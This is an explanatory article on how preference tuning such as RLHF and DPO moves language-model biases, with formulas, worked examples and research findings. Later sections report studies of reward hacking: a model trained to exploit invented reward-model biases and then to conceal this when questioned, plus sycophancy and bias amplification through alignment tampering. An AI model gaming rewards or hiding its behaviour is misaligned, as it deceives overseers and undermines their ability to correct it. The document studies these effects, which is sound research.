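# How preference tuning moves a language model's biases, and why the prompt decides what shows

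## What bias means here and how preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next word. People or other models compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Developers use preference tuning to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant and to stop it from producing prejudiced text. Suppose a user asks a preference-tuned model which age group is too slow to learn computers. The model declines and says that generalising about older people is harmful. The user then asks it to complete a sentence: "My neighbour is 82, so when her new laptop arrived she ..." The model writes "waited for her grandson to set it up", which fits the stereotype that older people can't use computers.

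### Bias as a tendency in outputs

Bias here means a systematic tendency in a model's outputs to favour or disfavour a group or a position across many comparable prompts, although nothing in the task calls for it. If a model writes once that a neighbour of 82 waited for a grandson to help, that doesn't show bias, since some people of 82 do wait for help. It becomes evidence of bias if the model repeatedly writes this for neighbours of 82 and writes "had it running by lunchtime" for neighbours of 32.

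The definition is broad on purpose. A stereotype is a lean in what the model associates with a group. A political lean is a lean in the positions it puts forward; *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) uses partisan orientation as a test case for what training does to values more generally. An unequal decision is a lean in outcomes, as when two loan applications differ only in the applicant's name and the model approves one more often. Training acts on all three by changing the probability of each possible output, so it helps to define them in terms of those probabilities. The definition doesn't depend on what a model believes or on whether a lean is unfair. For example, a model that writes "she" for most nurses matches the workforce in many countries, and people disagree about whether it should.

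### From base model to tuned model

The method began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, and the researchers fitted a scoring function to those choices. People can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or specify one, and much the same is true of a good answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their procedure is still the easiest to explain.

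Preference tuning builds on pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice the text suggests, but does not yet behave like an assistant. It also learns the patterns in its sources, including stereotypes.

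Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to reproduce them, using the same next-token method as before. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a set of roughly 13,000 prompts paired with example answers. Contractors no longer write most such examples. Meta, for example, generated many of Llama 3's with earlier versions of the model.

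Then the developer collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Meta's annotators compared two answers from two different models and marked how much better the winner was, and Meta then discarded the pairs that were close. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on the subject, points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong. This matters for bias because a comparison carries information only about how the answers differ. If both answers have the grandson setting up the laptop, the labeller chooses between them for some other reason, and the comparison does little to steer the model away from him.

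Asking a person about every answer that a model produces during training would cost far too much. So the developer trains another network, the reward model, to predict what the labellers would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B):

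P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

The exponential function turns each reward into a positive number, and the chance that a labeller prefers A is A's share of the total. That chance depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 95% when A's is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins.

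The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' own demonstrations had an average reward of 0. The rewards reflect whatever the labellers tend to like, including their own leanings.

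Now reinforcement learning can begin. The language model generates answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, short for proximal policy optimization) shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Left alone, this tends to go wrong. The reward model is a rough guide that holds only for answers resembling those it learned from, and if training pushes the score ever higher, the language model can collapse into a few odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For each answer y, what training tries to make as large as possible, on average, is:

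r(y) − β · log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, q(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model has about 0.23 subtracted from its reward. The average of the log ratio over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why researchers call this a "KL penalty". Because of the penalty, preference tuning reweights what the reference model could already write. The whole procedure, including the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

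Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The objective above has an exact solution, and they ran that solution backwards. Given a tuned model and its reference model, one can work out which reward would have produced the tuned model: it is β · log( p(y) / q(y) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a quantity to minimise that involves the two models and the stored comparisons and nothing else. With A as the answer that the labeller preferred and B as the one the labeller rejected:

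loss = −log σ( β · log( p(A) / q(A) ) − β · log( p(B) / q(B) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in rewards into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each training step makes A more likely relative to B, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. The method, DPO for short, needs no separate reward model and no new answers generated during training. Its drawback is that the model learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may have come from a different model, rather than from answers it is currently producing, as in RLHF. Meta addressed this for Llama 3 by tuning in six rounds and collecting new comparisons from its latest models in each.

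### What developers combine now

Training pipelines in 2025 and 2026 apply these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The preference stage uses DPO, and most of its data involves no human comparisons. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs match a preferred answer from a large Qwen3 model with a rejected answer from a much smaller one, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. A GPT model judged another 125,000. It is unclear how far commercial developers have gone in the same direction because, as Lambert notes, nobody outside knows the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

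The reinforcement learning that follows DPO in such a pipeline often differs from Ouyang and colleagues'. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, a fixed rule replaces the reward model. For example, an answer to a maths problem earns a reward if it is right. According to Tam, this method trained the current generation of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Where no rule can check an answer, some developers write a rubric, have a judge model grade each criterion, and combine the grades into a reward, an approach that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes alongside the older ones. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first produces separate specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merges their abilities through on-policy distillation, in which one model learns to match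 the specialists on text that it generates itself.

The source of the reward matters for bias. A rule that checks arithmetic doesn't directly reward or penalize a stereotype about older people and laptops, but comparisons, rubrics and judge models can.

Many writers still use "RLHF" for preference tuning of every sort, though the methods have changed. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper on the same models, lists supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. Meta tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation and gave better results, especially at following instructions. So Llama 3.1's post-training involved no reinforcement learning, as Tam also notes.

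Llama 3.1's training did involve a reward model. In rejection sampling, the language model generates about 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the developer uses that answer for supervised fine-tuning. The reward model's preferences thus reached Llama 3.1 through the choice of examples. Many studies of these models compare the base model with the tuned model that Meta released, and the difference between the two reflects every step in between. Such a comparison cannot show whether DPO caused a change, or even whether the change came from preference tuning rather than supervised fine-tuning. Separating these effects requires testing the model between stages.

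### Kinds of test, and what can happen to a bias

A direct test, also called explicit or overt, openly names the groups or the prejudice, as in "Are older people worse with computers?" An indirect test, also called implicit or covert, sets a task that can reveal a bias without naming it. The sentence about the neighbour is an indirect test because it mentions an age, but the model only has to say what happened to the laptop.

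Either kind of test can also restrict the answers a model can give. Tam notes that a model that must agree or disagree with a statement on a political questionnaire cannot set out both sides, as it could if given an open sentence. The prompt context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the instructions, the format, and the user's dialect and stated identity. A lean that appears in one context may be absent in another.

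Suppose a base model recommends the younger of two equally qualified applicants 65 times out of 100, and also tends to make older characters the clumsy ones when it writes stories. A developer tunes it on comparisons of hiring advice.

*Removal* means that the bias is gone in every format and setting tested, including those that training didn't use, so the recommendations now split evenly and the stories treat old and young alike. This is the most demanding of the possible findings because it has to hold in every test so far, and the next test may overturn it.

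*Relocation* means that the bias decreases in one format, setting or form but persists or grows in another. For example, the recommendations split evenly, but the older characters are as clumsy as before.

*Reversal* means the model comes to favour the group it used to disfavour. For example, the older applicant now gets the recommendation 65 times out of 100.

A model that declines to choose between the applicants shows no lean in that format, but its refusal is not evidence that the lean has gone. A careful study therefore reports the refusal rate, the share of prompts the model declines to answer, next to its measure of bias. All three terms also describe a change, so researchers have to measure the model both before and after tuning. The example of the neighbour's laptop would count as relocation if the base model had answered the open question about age groups with the stereotype. If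 nobody tested the base model, a study can report only that the tuned model declines in one format and gives the stereotype in the other.

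## Where probability goes when an output is penalised

A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the answers it could give to a prompt. When training makes one answer less likely, the other answers together become more likely by the same amount. A bias can therefore shift to another answer even when training works as intended, because the probability that leaves a crude stereotype may go to a fair answer, a refusal or a politer version of the same stereotype. Where the probability goes depends on the rewards and, in practice, on how the training algorithm behaves.

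### The optimum of the penalised objective

The exact solution to the penalised objective, which Rafailov and colleagues ran backwards to derive DPO, is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for y, written q(y) in the previous section, and π*(y|x) is an ideally tuned model's probability for y. As before, r(x,y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential turns the reward into a multiplier that is 1 for a reward of zero, larger than 1 for a positive reward and smaller than 1 for a negative one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to 1. Since Z(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, papers often leave it out and write π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ), where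 ∝ means "is proportional to".

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula above. At the best possible distribution, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. Every answer must therefore have the same net return, which is its reward minus its penalty. This means r(x,y) − β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the same for every y, and solving for π*(y|x) gives the formula.

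Because an exponential is always above zero, this reweighting leaves some probability on any answer that the reference model could give, as long as the answer's reward is finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum.

It also fixes how answers share the probability that a penalised one loses. For any two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and leaves:

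π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) · exp( ( r(x,A) − r(x,B) ) / β )

Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original probability ratio. An answer can also gain probability without being rewarded, because another answer lost some.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. Each prompt x has its own starting probabilities, rewards and Z(x), so at the optimum, an improvement on one prompt does not by itself produce an improvement on another.

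### A worked example

Suppose a user asks which age group is too slow to learn computers, and the reference model can give only four answers: a crude stereotype ("Old people, they're hopeless"), a counter-stereotype ("Plenty of people learn in their eighties"), a refusal, or a politely worded stereotype ("Many seniors understandably find new technology overwhelming"). The starting probabilities and rewards below are invented.

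| Answer | Reference probability | r/β | Multiplier | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude stereotype | 0.60 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| Counter-stereotype | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.36 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | +1 | 2.72 | 0.272 | 0.40 |
| Polite stereotype | 0.05 | +1 | 2.72 | 0.136 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.688, which is Z(x), and dividing each product by 0.688 gives the last column. The probability of the crude form falls almost to zero. The probability of the polite form quadruples, because in this example the raters liked its considerate tone and the reward model learned to score it as highly as a refusal. The counter-stereotype rises from 0.25 to 0.36 although its reward is zero.

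After tuning, stereotyped answers of both kinds fall from 65% to 24%, partly because the tuned model refuses 40% of the time. Among answers that aren't refusals, the stereotyped share still falls, from 72% to 40%. The polite version made up 8% of all stereotyped answers before tuning and makes up 82% afterwards, so a test that searches for crude wording would show almost no bias.

Stronger training increases the total share of stereotyped answers. Halving β doubles every value of r/β, which cuts the crude stereotype to 0.1% but raises the polite one to 27%, so the total rises from 24% to a little over 27%. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the refusal and the polite stereotype in their original ratio of two to one, and the stereotyped share approaches a third. A different reward would help. If the polite stereotype also had an r/β of −3, with β at its original value, the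 total would fall to about 6%.

Now take a second prompt, the sentence about the neighbour of 82 and her new laptop. Suppose that the reference model's endings split in the same proportions and that the reward model scores all four alike, perhaps because no labeller ever compared endings to such a sentence. All four multipliers are then equal, Z(x) cancels them, and nothing changes. It makes no difference whether the common score is high or low. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum as it was. Stereotyped answers would stay at 65% on the second prompt while they fell to 24% on the first, and that is relocation. (In a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one can also change the answers to another.)

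### How real training departs from the formula

Training may not reach the result the formula describes. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, only approximates that result, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. An answer that the model never generates during training receives no reward, so a fair answer with a tiny starting probability can stay rare even if the reward model would score it highly.

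A weak penalty may also lead a model to repeat a few outputs. In theory, a smaller β only tilts the distribution more steeply, but a real network cannot represent every possible distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid. Ideally, the trained model would give only valid outputs and keep the reference model's relative preferences among them. If the network cannot represent that distribution, the paper argues, a small β pushes training towards repeating a few valid outputs. The prediction is qualitative, and the paper illustrates it on a toy model. With β at zero, the objective has no tie to the reference model, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that it then favours putting all probability on whatever earns the top reward. In the worked example, a model that always gave the polite stereotype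 would score as well as one that always refused.

DPO departs from the formula in a different way. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the reference model. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 0.10. If training moves the preferred answer to 0.20 and the rejected one to 0.05, the ratio is four to one. If training instead moves them to 0.04 and 0.01, the ratio and the loss are the same, but both answers have become less likely, and 0.15 of probability has moved to answers outside the comparison.

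*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that second outcome. It proves that the same DPO loss can be derived from a narrower objective, whose penalty covers only the answers stored in the data, usually two per prompt, rather than every possible answer. The best solution to this narrower problem cuts both stored answers to at most 37% of their reference probability, provided that some answer outside the data earns at least as high a reward, which is nearly always true. The proof covers ideal solutions rather than the path training takes, but many experiments show the same drop.

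### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect *likelihood displacement*. During training, the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss falls as intended. They call the effect benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning.

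Earlier papers attributed displacement to the size of the model, interference between many training examples, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs any of these by using a simpler setting. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten different prompts. They used three small open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

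The probability of the preferred token dropped at some point in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was benign, because the tokens that gained were lower-case "yes" and versions with a leading space. When the two tokens in a pair had similar meanings, some probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", some of the probability moved to "No" and "Never".

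The proposed explanation depends on how the model represents tokens. To choose the next token, a model compresses the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and compares it with a similar list for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with related meanings tend to have lists that point in related directions. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the direction of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction cancels a large component that they share, roughly their negativity. What remains can point in a direction that has little to do with "No", and any token that lies in that direction gains probability, including "Yes".

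For answers longer than one token, the similarity of the hidden embeddings along the two answers matters too. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the hidden embeddings over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums (a number that grows as they point the same way), and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by it and trained models on sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the higher the scores, the further the preferred answers' probability fell, without exception. Pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the effect.

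They then tried a practical task, training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request in a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and only 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models also refused less often on prompts held back for testing. The training data didn't reward helpfulness, so this wasn't the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

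Both models already refused fairly often, and the refusal rate fell because both stored answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO had to push one refusal below another very similar one, and this moved probability from both to answers that complied. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusals became more common instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

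Data meant to reduce stereotypes could contain the same kind of pair. If both answers in a comparison decline to generalise about older people and differ only in phrasing, DPO may lower the probability of both, and a stereotyped answer could be among those that gain. This is an inference, since Razin and colleagues measured refusals, not stereotypes. They also leave open where the probability goes in general, because outside simple settings it is hard to classify the answers that gain as good or bad.

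### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) predict in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that much of the lost probability goes to whichever option was already most likely. They call this the *squeezing effect*, and it follows from how networks produce probabilities. A network gives every option a raw score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When a training step pushes one option down, its score falls, and the score of every other option rises in proportion to that option's current probability, so likely options get a larger boost than unlikely ones.

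If we treat the four answers from the worked example as options in a simple classifier and push down only the polite stereotype, with a single step of size 1, its probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The crude stereotype rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while the counter-stereotype drops from 0.25 to 0.21 and the refusal from 0.10 to 0.07. The total share of stereotyped answers rises from 65% to 72%, even though the step penalised a stereotype. Under the ideal formula, an equal cut to the polite stereotype would raise the other three in proportion, to 0.62, 0.26 and 0.10.

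Ren and Sutherland prove that, in simple classifiers, penalising an option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining option. Among the other options, those that are already likely tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. This effect tends to be stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few options, and when the penalised option was already unlikely. DPO is more complicated because it also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, and because an answer consists of many tokens in sequence, so they checked the prediction on language models.

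The experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. During training, the researchers tracked the probability of the datasets' answers, rephrasings of them, answers to other questions and random sentences. Under DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability went, they looked at the token to which the model gave the highest probability at each position in the preferred answer. The combined log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger rise than the preferred answers had gained under supervised fine-tuning.

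Ren and Sutherland note that the most likely tokens may not form a good answer, and that squeezing reinforces the model's existing leanings. If the most likely ending to the sentence about the neighbour is that her grandson sets up the laptop, squeezing would make that ending more common, whatever the training pairs were about.

Because DPO trains on stored answers from other sources, the rejected answer is often one that the model in training would hardly ever write, and the squeeze is strongest when the answer being pushed down is already unlikely. Ren adds in a later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), that the squeeze gets worse as DPO continues, because each step makes the rejected answer less likely. As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland tested supervised fine-tuning on both the rejected and preferred answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be unlikely.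 With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model was preferred to one trained the usual way 47% of the time before DPO and 69% of the time after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%.

The two accounts differ on which outputs gain probability, because Razin and colleagues look at the direction in which a training step moves the network, while Ren and Sutherland look at which outputs were already likely. The accounts are compatible, and in the formal analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where the probability goes depends on both the starting probabilities and how similarly the network treats the answers involved. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related spillover, in which a DPO step on one comparison also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. With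 many comparisons in the data, these side effects interfered with one another.

### How common displacement is with current methods

Displacement appears to be normal with DPO. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers that report it, including Nvidia's technical report on its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found it in Llama 3-8B on test data the model had not trained on. They trace it partly to pairs in UltraFeedback whose preferred and rejected answers are nearly identical. In one pair, the prompt asks the model to choose between female and male, and both answers are "Female." The researchers also calculated that in 71.4% of test pairs, a small step that lowers the rejected answer's probability would also lower the preferred answer's.

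The damage grows with the amount of training. Pipano and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became still less likely in each of the next three passes. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred the tuned model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With a modified loss designed to resist displacement, the rate stayed at about 51%. After one pass, DPO did slightly better than the modified loss, so displacement had done no visible harm at that stage.

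Razin and colleagues also think that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has improved many models' results there. An open-ended question has many good answers, and probability that leaves one can easily move to another. Harm is more likely where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about maths and reasoning, where several groups have found that DPO lowers performance. By the same logic, a question with one fair answer and several stereotyped ones would be risky.

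Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers reduces the problem but does not remove it. Many reasoning models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a single GRPO update on one maths problem at a time, starting from the same model each time. On some problems the correct answers barely gained probability or even became less likely, typically where the wrong answers were almost right and shared most of their steps with the correct ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to use a search engine. The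 probability of correct answers declined while the reward was still rising. Late in training, a further update lowered that probability on more than half of the sampled questions, and training collapsed soon afterwards.

Developers still have reason to penalise bad answers. In the first of these GRPO studies, average performance on maths fell by 1.3% when training dropped the penalties and only raised the probability of good answers. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected answers may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. Researchers also disagree about what to do with the pairs that cause displacement. Razin and colleagues discard them. Yang and colleagues keep them but give the rejected answer less weight in the loss, which makes the preferred answers more likely but leaves a smaller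 gap between the two. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and instead uses a curriculum that orders the training examples based on their difficulty.

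## Biases that enter through raters and reward models

The formula for the ideal tuned model takes the rewards as given. In practice they come from comparisons, which record which of two answers a rater preferred but not why. Suppose an 82-year-old customer asks which laptop to buy. One reply explains memory and battery life clearly, then suggests asking a grandchild to set up the laptop. The other is muddled and doesn't mention grandchildren. A rater picks the first because it is clear. If clear replies in the data mention grandchildren more often than muddled ones do, the reward model can use those mentions to predict what raters will choose. Training then rewards mentioning grandchildren as well as clarity, even if no rater is prejudiced.

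### Alignment tampering

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how far this can go when raters compare a model's own answers, as they do in RLHF. They define alignment tampering as what happens when a model's outputs shape the preference data so that RLHF strengthens an unwanted behaviour. To produce this effect, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". Some answers were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the topic. The others were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention "AI". The word stands in for a bias and is easy to count with a program.

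The model then went through standard preference tuning. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance on 1,000 prompts, at 36.1% against 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

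The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to prefer the word "AI". On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the word higher 76.9% of the time, and the average rewards were 5.84 with it and 5.23 without it. In the formula for the ideal tuned model, with β at 0.1, that gap of 0.61 multiplies the odds of an answer mentioning "AI" by about 450, which is enough to raise the share of such answers from 19% to 99%. In the experiment, the share rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO.

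The bias also grew without further training of the language model. Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model only to pick the best of N answers, as in Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 3.1. The share of picked answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 20% with one answer to choose from to 60% with sixteen. Best-of-N sampling also amplified all nine other biases that Hahm and colleagues tried, including claims that women are superior to men, praise of militarism and promotion of Coca-Cola.

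The amplification depended on the link between the bias and quality. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, choosing from sixteen answers raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When both kinds were equally good, the share did not rise. The study also tested four public reward models that scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. Selecting answers with these models still increased the share containing "AI", because the better answers contained the word.

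The researchers tested whether the data alone could transmit the bias by using the skewed comparisons to tune two ordinary models in which "AI" had no link to quality. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases were much smaller than the engineered model's. In a separate test with best-of-N sampling, amplification appeared once 5% of the comparisons had the skewed pattern.

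Attempts to prevent the effect reduced the gains in quality. Two reward-modelling methods designed to ignore irrelevant features held the share to at most 59% and 67% under PPO, but the tuned models' win rates against the original model reached only 64% and 70%, compared with over 90% for a method that let the share reach 100%. Collecting new comparisons from the tuned model and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

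These experiments show that preference tuning can amplify a bias that correlates with answer quality. Hahm and colleagues leave open how often such correlations occur in models that were not engineered to have them. The quality gap in the main experiment was also extreme, because many of the answers without "AI" contained harmful advice.

### Exploiting biases that the comparisons left out

A flawed reward can also change behaviour that no comparison covered. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models. One of these was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even when it is unsuitable.

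The researchers then sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward. A classifier counted how many of the invented biases each answer exploited, and this count served as the reward. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They held out five biases by removing examples in which any of them applied.

After DPO, the model more often exploited both the biases in the training data and the five held-out ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but the answer did not exploit it. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples would teach the model not to exploit those biases either.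 DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so when neither exploits a held-out bias, their not doing so has little effect, and the model still learns the general habit of exploiting whatever bias applies.

The synthetic documents used to train the model had already described the held-out biases, so the result shows that DPO strengthened a general tendency to act on known flaws, not that the model discovered flaws for itself. After a later round of DPO trained it to conceal the behaviour, the model almost stopped admitting to it when questioned but kept exploiting the biases. A request for a recipe could therefore reveal behaviour that a direct question would have missed.

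Familiar biases of this kind in ordinary models include sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and a preference for long answers. Hahm and colleagues class both as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended. One simple explanation is that comparisons are ambiguous. A longer answer is often more complete, and an agreeable one is often more polite, so a reward model can learn to score answers on length or agreement instead of the quality that raters had in mind.

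### Raters who judge by different criteria

Raters may also disagree about what makes an answer good. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples can include the rater's income, age or instructions. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to merge judgements based on different criteria.

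The researchers prove that standard training merges them by a voting rule called the Borda count. For an answer a among n possible answers:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over every answer b

Here P(a preferred to b) is the share of raters who would choose a over b, with ties counted as one half. An answer's Borda count is thus the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can represent any set of scores. Under those conditions, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula always ranks the answer with the higher Borda count above the other.

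Suppose an 82-year-old user asks how to set up a laptop, and the model can give three answers. The patronising answer is warm and suggests leaving it to a grandchild, the plain answer lists the steps, and the third is a refusal. Seventy per cent of the raters judge by warmth and thirty per cent by respect. The table shows how much each group values each answer, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, and the share of comparisons each answer wins against the other two.

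| Answer | Value to warmth raters (70%) | Value to respect raters (30%) | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patronising | 7 | 0 | 4.9 | 70% |
| Plain | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| Refusal | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 15% |

The reward model ranks the patronising answer first because it wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers. The plain answer averages 65%, winning 30% of its comparisons with the patronising answer and all of its comparisons with the refusal. Yet the plain answer's average value is much higher than the patronising answer's. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, so a warmth rater's one-point preference counts as much as a respect rater's eight-point preference. After training, the model gives the patronising answer even to users who would share the respect raters' view.

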